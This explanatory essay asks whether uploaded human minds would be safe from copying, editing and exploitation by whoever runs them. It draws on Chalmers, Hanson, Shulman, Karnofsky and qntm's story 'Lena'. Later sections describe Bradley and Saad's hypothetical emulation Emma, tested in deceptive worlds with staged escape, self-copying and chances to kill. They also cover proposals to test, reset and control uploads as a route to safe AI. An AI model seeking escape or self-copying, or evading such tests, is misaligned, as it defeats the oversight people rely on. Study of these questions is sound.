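# Would uploaded human minds be safe from copying, editing and exploitation?

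## What an upload is and why it would depend on whoever runs it

An upload is a hypothetical person who exists as software. To make one, engineers would scan a particular human brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. Researchers also call this a whole brain emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one, but the idea has had serious advocates since at least the 1980s, many of whom see it as a way to outlive the body. An upload would need a computer to run on, and somebody would control that computer. This host could be a company, a government, a relative, a thief or, in the best case, the upload.

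### From brain to software

The aim of uploading, according to Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), is software so faithful to a brain's physiology that it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same inner workings, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

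*Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) gives the most concrete description of the scan, in an essay set partly in an imagined hospital in the year 2110. Surgeons anaesthetise the patient, connect her blood vessels to pumps and flush her brain with chemicals that lock its proteins and fats in place. They stain the cell membranes with heavy metals, replace all the water with plastic resin, and harden the resin in an oven at 60°C. Diamond knives then cut the brain into strips 100 microns thick. An electron microscope photographs the surface of a strip, an ion beam burns away the top five nanometres, and the cycle repeats 20,000 times per strip. The process destroys the brain and produces a three-dimensional image of it.

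Software next traces every neuron in the image and estimates the type and strength of each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy shows little of the molecular detail that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron fires. Modellers therefore also want recordings of living brains to fill in the missing values. Once they have a working model, they start it in a state like that of a patient waking from deep anaesthesia.

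An upload also needs a body of some kind. Hayworth's patient gets a robot, with its sensors and motors wired to her simulated nerves. An upload could instead have a virtual body in virtual surroundings, where the host supplies everything it sees, hears and touches.

Hayworth's procedure is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls destructive uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers writes that many people expect this form to become feasible first. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would each attach to a single neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and then take its place, until no biological neurons remained. Non-destructive uploading would record the brain in enough detail to upload it while leaving it intact, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do this.

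The method affects how exposed the upload is. After a non-destructive scan, the original is still around, and Chalmers thinks it natural to hold that the original keeps the house, the savings and the friends. The upload would then start life with nothing of its own to pay a host with. After a destructive scan there is no rival claimant, but there is also no biological original left outside the machine to ask how the upload is doing. (Philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person or a newcomer with the same memories.)

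Everything that follows assumes that uploads would be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness deny this, because they hold that no non-biological system can have experiences. Functionalists hold that any system with the right causal organisation would be conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe and concludes that the person would remain conscious.

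The argument works only if the substitutes are perfect, and critics question whether they would be. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. A model would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail than most advocates suppose. If uploads can't be conscious, nobody inside the machine could suffer from overwork or confinement. The remaining victims would be biological people: those who died in destructive scans expecting to wake up, those whose secrets were in the data, and families who believed they were still talking to a relative.

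### How far the technology has got

As of late 2026, the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely belongs to a fruit fly. In September, an international team published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The largest human sample at that resolution in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Working models lag behind the maps. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual one that finds food, grooms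 itself and eats, controlled by a model of about 140,000 neurons. Learning, plasticity and hormonal changes are largely missing from it, according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In response, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, posted a preprint on an existing project in which her team trained a simulated worm connectome to walk a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November is an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of brain imaging of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That imaging is far too coarse to reproduce any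 one of them. None of this shows that human uploads are impossible, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulated individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original. But nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a fly's brain, and a human brain is far larger.

### The case for uploading

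The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of the benefits of uploading in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986). In the paper, a robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient, and gives the patient a button that switches between the clump and its model. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next. Once the whole mind is in the machine, the upload can turn up the computer's speed to think a thousand times faster. It can also examine and improve its own program, travel by laser beam to a distant body, or run in two machines at once. It can keep a copy on tape, to load into a blank computer if the first one is destroyed. "With enough copies, permanent death would be very unlikely," Moravec writes.

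A backup, or saved state, contains nothing that happened after it was made. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg on "partial deaths", in which an upload is destroyed and then restored without its latest memories. He thinks these seem less bad than ordinary death, which permanently ends experience and identity.

Hayworth makes the medical case for uploading, which he calls a cure for death and expects to end ageing and disease as well. His essay opens with a man who refuses brain surgery because it would stop all activity in his brain for an hour, and so dies of a burst aneurysm. Surgeons already perform this operation, and patients wake up with their memories. Hayworth takes this to show that a person consists of the stored pattern of memories and skills, which a scan could capture. He thinks people who turn down uploading are making the same mistake as the man who refused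 surgery.

Other advocates worry about being left behind. Moravec (1989) argues in *After Life* that long life loses much of its point if people must spend it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. Koene also starts from competition in *Embracing competitive developments*, arguing that evolution tuned the human mind for the survival of genes in one particular environment and that minds that want to last will have to adapt to others. Emulation would help, in Koene's view, because it gives "full access" to every operation underlying a mind, so people could experiment with new capabilities and even change what their minds find rewarding.

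The advocates' scenarios mostly leave no room for a bad host who might misuse these powers. Moravec addresses the reader as "you" and has you turn the speed control and edit the program yourself. Hayworth's patient goes home in her robot body, apparently with her computer inside it. Koene praises full access to the mind without specifying who would have it. Moravec does recognise that copies can be wronged. He writes that if two of them live separate lives for a year, whoever then kills one has murdered a unique human being. But nearly everything on his list of benefits is an operation on a program. A computer will carry out such operations for anyone with the right permissions, so a host who can speed an upload up can also slow it down or stop it.

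### Dependence on the host

Sandberg, himself an advocate of uploading, co-wrote the field's founding technical roadmap, *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which holds out the prospect of backup copies and "digital immortality". He also gave the plainest account of why an upload would be exposed. Anyone with access to the system could erase or change the upload's software and mental states. An upload has no self-contained body, so its survival depends on hardware that it may not control. It could also suffer what he calls "undetectable violations such as illicit copying".

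A biological person has some protection on each of these counts. The human body carries its own life support, an attacker has to get physically close to it, and nobody can rewrite a person's memories by logging in. Somebody will notice if a person is kidnapped, whereas copying an upload leaves the original unchanged, with nothing to report. An upload's safety therefore depends heavily on ordinary computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly think that developing emulation in the open would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot. They lean tentatively towards the first.

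The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski gives this exposure a more exact form, using a definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A when three conditions all hold:

1. B lacks something, x, that B needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get x only from A.
3. A "has it within his discretion to withhold x from B".

The definition is all-or-nothing, but Chomanski treats it as the extreme case and lets each condition hold to a degree. B is less vulnerable when B needs x less, when more parties other than A could supply x (provided they are independent of one another), or when A is less free to refuse.

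Suppose a company scans a retired teacher and runs her on its own servers. She needs computing time for every thought she has. Only the company can provide it, because only the company holds her data and the software that runs it. Since her contract also lets the company suspend any account at will, she is about as vulnerable as the definition allows.

Each condition could be loosened. If the company must keep a saved state whenever it stops her, she would lose time, perhaps years, but not her life. A second host with a recent saved state could run her instead, unless both firms rent machines from the same data centre. A law could forbid suspension without a hearing, but a suspended upload cannot contact a lawyer, so someone outside would have to watch for violations.

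The definition concerns things a host can withhold, so it fits some dangers better than others. Copying the teacher withholds nothing from her, unless her needs include exclusive control of her own data. A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. Adding a second host makes it harder for the first to deprive her of computing time, but it doubles the number of organisations that could secretly copy her.

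Chomanski distinguishes an upload's dependence on its host from the ways adults put themselves at other people's mercy in love, in friendship or on a plane. He argues that friends rarely hold the power of life and death, that passengers choose to fly, and that an upload cannot agree to its condition before it exists. He thinks a small child is a closer comparison, although an upload has an adult's mind and may never outgrow its dependence. His point about consent is weaker if the upload is the same person who volunteered to be scanned, because that person accepted the risk. But consent given before the scan can hardly cover every host who might later obtain the file.

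A person can also be vulnerable without being harmed. Chomanski imagines a genie who will give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but only if one man holds a remote control that can alter the child's personality or kill the child. He sees nothing wrong with accepting the offer in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but accepting it in a world of sadists would plainly be immoral. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so whether it is wrong to accept depends on what the person with the remote can be expected to do.

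Whoever runs an upload in a virtual world would have many more ways to control it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in a passage that Chomanski quotes, consider an artificial mind inside a simulation and describe its manager as having "godlike powers". The manager could adjust the mind's psychological parameters, send disasters, raise the dead, or undo the past by returning to a saved state. They conclude that such a manager would also have "the obligations of a god". A conscientious host can learn from this how much it owes the people on its machines, but the conclusion does not restrain a host that does not care. An upload has no obvious way to tell in advance which kind of host it will get.

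A careless or hostile host poses three main threats. The first is copying, which includes mind theft (running a copy without the upload's permission). The second is editing the upload's mind or the surroundings it perceives. The third is exploitation, in which the host puts the upload to work, or keeps it running, on terms the upload would refuse if it had anywhere else to go.

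## Could an upload stop others from copying it?

In "Lena", a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes (writing as qntm), the first person to be uploaded loses control of his brain scan. The story is written as an encyclopedia article from the future. Researchers scan Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, in 2031, and other people share and run the scan without his permission. Courts rule that he has no right to restrict its use. By the article's imagined date, copies of him have worked for a total of more than 152 billion years, as they experience time. Acevedo comes to see being uploaded as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. The copies may not know what has happened to them. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) points out that users have to convince each copy that the year is 2033 and that the original Acevedo is still alive, or it stops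 cooperating.

The title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. Engineers made it a standard test image for image-processing software without asking her, and in a 2019 documentary she said it was time she retired from tech. A commenter in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, was instead reminded of Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells laboratories have grown since 1951 without her consent. The court ruling in the story also has a real counterpart in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), in which California's Supreme Court held that a leukaemia patient did not own the cell line that researchers had developed from his spleen, although he could sue his doctor for hiding the research from him. Unlike a cell line, every copy of Acevedo has interests of its own and could sue.

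In January 2022 qntm published an essay explaining that "Lena" is about labour, not uploading, and in particular about employers for whom "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API" (an interface through which one program requests work from another). Its present-day example is Uber, whose drivers take their orders from an algorithm. Several MetaFilter readers admitted they had missed the point about labour. Another defended fiction that speculates about possible future problems for their own sake. When stickynotememo posted *Lena by qntm (2021)* to the forum Hacker News in 2026, one commenter argued that nobody should take the technology literally, because the users in the story repeat the routine for winning a copy's cooperation every time they start one, when they could do it once and save the result. That is a fair point about the plot, but the shortcut would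 make the danger worse, because a host could wear down one copy's resistance, save that state and start every later copy from it.

Other stories differ on who orders the copying. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a copy wakes to find that his original has disabled the command that would let him shut himself down. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a woman pays a company to copy her mind so that the copy can run her house. The copy refuses, so a technician speeds up its clock and leaves it with nothing to do for what feels like months, until it begs for work. In the animated series *Pantheon*, a company abducts an engineer and scans him by a method that kills him. Only the last is theft in the ordinary sense. In the other two, the copy is ordered by the person with the best claim to control it. Winning his court case would therefore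 have protected Acevedo's copies only if Acevedo himself treated them well.

### Why anyone would steal a mind

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson uses standard social science to forecast a society of uploads, which he calls ems. He expects most ems to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The investments are large in this society, where an employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

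An upload's secrets are more exposed than those of an ordinary kidnapping victim. A prisoner can refuse to talk, and an interrogator cannot undo a mistake. But someone who holds a saved state of an upload can question a copy, delete it when it becomes suspicious, and start again from the same moment with a better approach. The thief might not even need to ask questions, since Hanson thinks uploads could read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states.

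The profit motive looks weaker than it did when Hanson wrote. He assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which would leave plenty of work for ems. Belkin (2026) argues in *Lena, or the road not taken* that there will probably never be economic demand for simulated brains, because they did not evolve for modern tasks and engineered systems do those tasks better. If so, nobody would steal Acevedo to have him do office work, but a blackmailer or someone who enjoys cruelty would still have a reason to steal him.

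Hanson is fairly relaxed about theft and writes that there are many strategies against it. In his forecast, ems want reliable records of their copy history and can usually verify whom they are dealing with, while surveillance and better operating systems help to protect property. He also expects mind theft to provoke moral outrage and charity. Much of this would help to catch thieves or comfort victims, but less of it would prevent the theft. Hanson concedes that worldwide control of copying would need surveillance that is hard to manage. His ems can also afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, which would give thieves more files to steal.

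Some of Hanson's ems let anyone copy and run them. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a story written as a legal explainer, gives a reason. LoadBear had himself frozen in 2028, and a society of enthusiasts scanned his brain in 2037. He invites everyone to copy him so that there will be too many backups for anyone to delete them all. His licence forbids torture and requires that copies have contact with the outside world, but it is their only protection from the people running them.

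### Attackers, defenders and the odds of a leak

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think the risks depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in CPU cycles, the units of work a processor does, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if cycles are easy to steal. A thief who can steal computing time as well as an upload can also run that upload for free.

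Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative support for open development depends on whether developers can fix the flaws that outsiders will find in published code. If they can't, the main effect of publishing it is to give a working emulator to anyone with a stolen scan. Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while processors are slower and its effects would be more gradual. Slow processors would also limit thieves, since each stolen copy would tie up a lot of hardware.

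Encryption protects an upload in storage, but not necessarily while it is running. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley explains that cloud companies often encrypt data while sending it and then process it unencrypted. He said fully encrypted computers were technically feasible, but nobody built them because they were inconvenient. An upload run this way would be exposed for as long as it was awake, much longer than a bank transfer. Chip makers have since started selling processors that decrypt data only inside the chip, though researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from them.

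Homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, would go further by letting a host run an upload without being able to read its thoughts. The host could still duplicate the encrypted file and run the duplicate, but would get no secrets or usable work from it, because only the holder of the key could make sense of the output. For now the method is far too slow for anything as large as a brain, and somebody still has to hold the key. A disturbing side effect is that if an upload can be conscious under encryption, so can the duplicate, and nobody outside could find out how it was doing.

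An AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the company trying to fix them first. AI can also help programmers write machine-checkable proofs that a piece of code is free of certain kinds of flaw. These proofs prevent whole classes of attack on the code they cover, but they don't stop an employee who has the password from copying the upload.

Even good security is likely to fail if an upload lives long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the retired teacher from the previous section has a host with a 1% chance each year of leaking her file. The chance of 50 years without a leak is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that her file gets out. If she stores copies with ten hosts in case one loses her file, and each has the same independent risk, the chance of at least one leak rises to 1 minus 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 99%.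 To reduce that chance to 1%, each host's yearly risk would have to be about one in 50,000.

The ten hosts would probably not be independent. If they all ran the same software, one flaw could expose all ten at once. That would lower the chance of any leak towards the 39% for a single host, but each leak would be larger. Either way, one leak is enough to lose control of a file, because a thief who returns it can keep a duplicate and nobody can prove that no other copies exist. Advocates' main reasons for uploading are a very long life and plenty of backups, and both make a leak more likely. A teacher who hoped to spend a thousand years with that one host would be almost certain to lose control of her file.

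### Who is wronged

Suppose a thief copies the teacher's file on Monday night and starts the copy on Tuesday, while she carries on at home without noticing. Whether the thief has wronged her, the copy or both depends partly on what makes a later person the same as an earlier one. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards psychological views, which require continuity of memory and other mental states. Another 17% leaned towards biological views, which require the same brain or organism to survive, and 12% thought identity depended on some further fact.

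Branching is a problem for the psychological views. Both women remember Monday equally well. If each were identical to Monday's teacher, they would be identical to each other, yet one is in her garden and the other is in a thief's machine. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, explains that accounts of this type therefore need a non-branching clause. In its simplest form, the clause is that continuity makes someone the same person only if it does not split. Taken strictly, this would mean that the thief ended the teacher's existence just by starting the copy, although nothing inside her had changed. Some philosophers hold instead that a person survives as her closest continuer. That can separate a biological original from her upload, but two runs of the same file on identical machines could be equally close continuers.

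The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that such puzzles put too much weight on identity. In one of his cases, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and he was willing to describe the patient as surviving as both people. On his view, what matters is relation R, which the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. R can hold between one person and two, although identity cannot. So on Monday night the teacher is related to both of Tuesday's women in the way people are ordinarily related to themselves the next day. If she learned that a thief was going to torture the copy, she would have the same reason for dread as if he were going to torture her. The copy, who remembers going to bed at home, could fairly say that somebody had abducted her.

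Biological theorists would hold that the copy is a different person from the teacher. On that view, the thief has invaded the teacher's privacy and created a second person who knows her passwords and can impersonate her, but has not abducted her. The thief still may not enslave the copy, just as parents may not enslave the children they bring into existence. The thief might argue that the copy has no complaint because she would not exist without the theft, but at most that excuses creating her.

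Chalmers, who leans towards thinking that people survive uploading but is not sure, accepts that a copy "presumably has some rights" even while the original is alive. He is uneasy about whether they are the same rights as the original's. That unease makes sense for ownership of a house, because two people with the same past cannot each be the sole owner, and we need some theory to decide between them. But both can be protected from torture. The copy's claim to that protection rests on her capacity to suffer, so anyone who accepts that she is conscious has to accept the claim, whether or not they think she is the same person as the original.

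The teacher's pleasant life does not seem to make up for the copy's miserable one, because after Monday night the copy feels all of the misery and none of the pleasure. The thief might appeal to Parfit, who thought his view should make people attach less moral importance to the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person cannot simply make up for a harm to another. But Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, denies that conclusions about what matters in survival carry over to moral theory in this way.

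The copy's claim also rules out deletion, the obvious remedy. Acevedo wanted all his copies deleted, and the teacher might want the same if the police found hers. But by then the copy would have months or years of her own experience, and deleting her without her agreement would be killing her. If pirating a digital mind is like kidnapping, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman suggest, then the copy is a victim who will need a new host and somebody to pay for it.

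### What safety from copying would take

An upload could not, on its own, stop a determined host from copying it, because the host's machines store and process all of its data. It could improve its odds by running on hardware that the host cannot read, using software that has been proved secure, and keeping few backups in few places, though having fewer backups would make it easier to destroy. An upload that owned its computer would have one less party to trust, but it would still have to keep out thieves.

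If an upload lived for centuries, these measures would probably fail at least once, so to be safe it would also need protection that still worked after a leak. The law would have to treat every running copy as a person, no matter who made it, and let it sue its own original. Someone would also have to find the copies. As long as emulation required rare and expensive computers, inspectors could watch the few sites able to run a human mind. Once the hardware became cheap, a thief could run a copy at home, even from a file stolen decades earlier.

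## Who could edit an upload or control its surroundings?

A host would have three powers over a mind on its machines. It could change the mind, for instance by strengthening some simulated synapses and weakening others. It could reset the mind to a saved state, undoing every change since then. If the upload lived in a virtual world, the host could also decide what the upload saw and heard.

These powers require very different amounts of knowledge. To remove one memory from the retired teacher, or make her fond of the company that runs her, a technician would have to know how her brain stores such things, and neuroscientists are far from knowing that. A reset requires no neuroscience, since the technician only stops one file and starts another, so hosts would have this power as soon as the first upload was running. Some early uploads might forget without any reset. *Does davidad's uploading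 moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion among researchers on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that an upload would resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. This could happen if the software failed to reproduce the way synapses change with experience, and the upload would then not remember how its host had treated it.

### Copy, test, delete

A host that can't rewrite a mind could still shape one by running many copies and keeping the one it likes best. Shulman (2010) analyzed how far such selection could go in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

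Shulman starts with productivity. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when they are asleep. An employer could regularly save an upload's state and find the save from when it was at its best. For each short job, the employer would start a copy from that saved state, delete it when the job was done, and give its computing power to the next copy. If the job needed background reading, one copy would do it, and the employer would save that copy and start the others from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour.

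The employer could train copies the same way, by trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of them, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and the employer could then copy the successes without knowing why they worked.

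The employer could also select for loyalty. It would put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor their software as they responded, until it found a saved state it trusted. A copy's values would normally drift with new experience, so the employer would replace each copy with a fresh one from that saved state before that happened.

Shulman's uploads accept all this willingly. Some believe they survive as long as a close enough copy does. Others are like a soldier willing to die for her country, and might die a hundred million times if other copies could carry on their life's projects. But a host could do the same to the teacher without her consent. She would wake up on what seemed an ordinary morning, work for an hour and disappear, and the next copy would know nothing about it.

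### Would competition favour superorganisms?

Shulman expects superorganisms to drive other uploads out of an unregulated market. Suppose the hardware for one upload rents for $10 an hour, and an ordinary upload completes ten tasks an hour. Employers can always make more copies, so wages fall until they just cover the hardware, at $1 a task. A superorganism that completes 30 tasks an hour on the same hardware breaks even at 33 cents a task. Once it has pushed the price down that far, the ordinary upload earns $3.33 an hour and can't pay for its hardware.

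Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggests a kinder arrangement in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Temporary copies would finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run slowly to save money. But even slow retirements would cost money, so a host that deleted its workers could charge less than one that let them retire.

A government could ban such methods, but Shulman argues that an economy of uploads might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed these methods could soon be far richer and better armed than its rivals. It might also be harder to deter. He imagines a war between a power made up of superorganisms and one made up of individuals who each want to go on living. Either side can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the individuals struck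 first, each would face a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms would lose the same share of their members, but they delete and replace members every day, and could make new ones once they had built more hardware with the spoils.

The same method would make a government very hard to overthrow. It could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one trusted saved state, enough for one officer per resident, and replace every officer before doubts set in. Its leaders would have less reason than past dictators to fear that soldiers would refuse an order. Shulman points out that such a force could just as well uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. What the force did would depend on who had chosen the saved state.

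Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that both evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but much less in a nation or a species. He takes this as a sign that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. In a large mind, values may be tangled up with everything else the mind has learned, rather than stored in a small separate file that somebody can copy from one part to another.

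Hanson thinks constant resets would also slow innovation. When copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains with fewer drawbacks. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay to live.

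Hanson's objections are stronger against one group taking over the world than against a host abusing the uploads on its own servers, because he agrees that strong loyalty is common at the scale of a firm. He also accepts that ems would need enforceable rights to stop copies of other ems from robbing or enslaving them.

### A world the host controls

Karnofsky argues that whoever controls an upload's virtual environment could have "almost unlimited control" over the person inside. A host could put the teacher in a room with no door. It could also deceive her without editing her mind, for example by showing her forged letters from her daughter.

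Karnofsky also describes how such control could become permanent, which he calls lock-in. In his example, a community of uploads forms a government that turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. The ruler then reprograms the environment so that nobody can ever change who is in power. If a challenge is about to succeed, the software blocks it or resets everything to an earlier state. The ruler does not age, and the virtual world does not wear out. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space colonisation it might be light-years from anyone who cared to.

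The same control could protect people. A virtual world could have no signal for being punched or shot, which would make physical violence impossible. Its inhabitants would never need to experience hunger, disease or severe pain. Karnofsky adds that software that resets a society could be set to prevent dictatorship instead of preserving it. However, someone would have to decide in advance what counted as dictatorship, and a mistake in the definition might be permanent too.

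In a companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, he sketches some rights that uploads might start with, as part of a deliberately optimistic scenario:

- a prepaid contract with the server company, long enough to last until at least 100 years after the biological original's birth
- full information about their situation and how to contact key people
- a starting environment without violence or suffering, and a bank account with some money in it
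- no significant change to their environment without their consent
- an end to their running if they ask for it

These rights would help the teacher a good deal if a private company ran her under the laws of a functioning state. The company could not legally suspend her on a whim or put her in a room with no door. But the list is only illustrative, and it includes no right against changes to the mind itself. A host that could edit her mind could make her agree to a new environment, and one that could reset her could keep resetting her and asking again until she said yes. Her right to stop would also be of little use if she could ask only through a channel the host controlled.

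None of these rights would bind a host that also wrote the law. The ruler in Karnofsky's lock-in example begins by repealing them. This could happen even in Karnofsky's optimistic scenario, which lets large groups of uploads found virtual states that set their own regulations. If the government of such a state also ran the servers, the uploads would have nobody else to appeal to.

Even a separate government might not defend them for long. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a later LessWrong post, argues that democracies stay stable partly because their people could rise up, which uploads on private servers could not do. The post's author hopes that early uploads would shape laws and technology in their own favour, but concedes that humanity has a poor record, with factory farming existing alongside animal cruelty laws. Most countries protect children fairly well, although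 children can't overthrow a government either. Uploads might not get the same protection, because every voter has been a child but few, at least at first, would ever have been uploads.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Bradley and Saad imagine a company using all three powers at once, for what it considers good reasons. The story is set in 2080, decades after AI disasters led governments to ban the most advanced systems. The company, OpenMind, turns to brain emulation instead, and safety rules require it to show that its emulation, Emma, will not turn against humanity.

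Emma begins as an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans. She spends the equivalent of several million years in incoherent states, the later ones resembling dreams or psychosis, before she can think clearly. OpenMind then tests her in virtual worlds that she believes are real. It lets her believe she has escaped, and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It links forbidden thoughts to fear and anxiety until she stops having them, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she stays loyal. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or less than two years of real time. Tests on groups of copies take another 10 billion subjective years before the general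 release.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. The ones closest to editing are brainwashing, deception, destruction (of the many copies it deletes) and stunting, which means holding back her abilities, including her capacity to reflect on her own values. The others are wrongful creation, suffering, surveillance, exploitation, confinement and disenfranchisement. They claim that safety testing could easily involve each of these wrongs, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all of them. They also claim that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would be enough to require a justification.

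OpenMind might reply that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race that each of them fears. The company might instead train Emma to agree to her treatment. Bradley and Saad see two problems with this engineered consent. Emma could not have consented to the training that produced her consent, because the training came first. Her consent would also have to be informed, but the tests work only if she doesn't know what is going on.

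Emma is not an upload, because her mind did not come from any single person's brain. In the story, uploading a particular person would take another large technological leap. Some of Emma's troubles would therefore not apply to an upload. A good scan of the teacher should produce a coherent mind from the start, without millions of years of confusion, although failed early attempts might resemble Emma's first stages. The teacher could also consent before her scan, which Emma never could, although later edits could remove the upload's ability to withdraw that consent.

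The deception, erasure and adjustment would also work on the teacher, since they require only access to a running mind. They might be worse for her, because she has a real past to lose and real relatives the host could impersonate, and the values it adjusted would be ones she had formed over a lifetime.

### Uploads as a route to safe AI

Some people who worry about AI have a motive similar to OpenMind's. For years they have proposed uploads as a way to make advanced AI safe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that uploads of particular people would be a relatively known quantity, with human goals, whereas an AI designed from scratch might have almost any goals. Uploads could also think fast. A project with a four-year lead over its rivals that ran its researchers at a thousand times human speed would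 give them 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

The idea still had supporters in January 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, reported that two of its leading figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for example through uploading, and leave aligning AI to the smarter people who resulted. AI has advanced so much faster than brain emulation that this order now looks unlikely without a very long pause in AI development.

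The plan works only if the uploads are trustworthy, which gives the people running it a reason to test them. Salamon mentioned the possibility of repeatedly booting someone up, testing them each time and placing them in carefully designed roles. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison where guards can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. She also joked that Big Brother could use saved states to keep people's goals as he wanted them. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* is optimistic about uploads but gives two more motives for controlling them. It says that torture could make almost any upload betray its original, and that an upload would tend to drift from the original's goals over time. Shulman's remedy for drift is to delete the upload and start again.

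The plan also gives the people running it a reason to avoid editing uploads, which are trusted more than other AI because they would work like human beings. In the 2023 discussion, one participant said that we know roughly how human minds go wrong, and proposed checking that an upload's responses have the same causes as those of a biological brain. Every edit makes that comparison less reassuring, and Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". If the people running the project understood this reasoning, they would be reluctant to edit their uploaded researchers' minds. They would have much less reason to avoid resetting or deceiving the uploads, since neither makes a mind less human.

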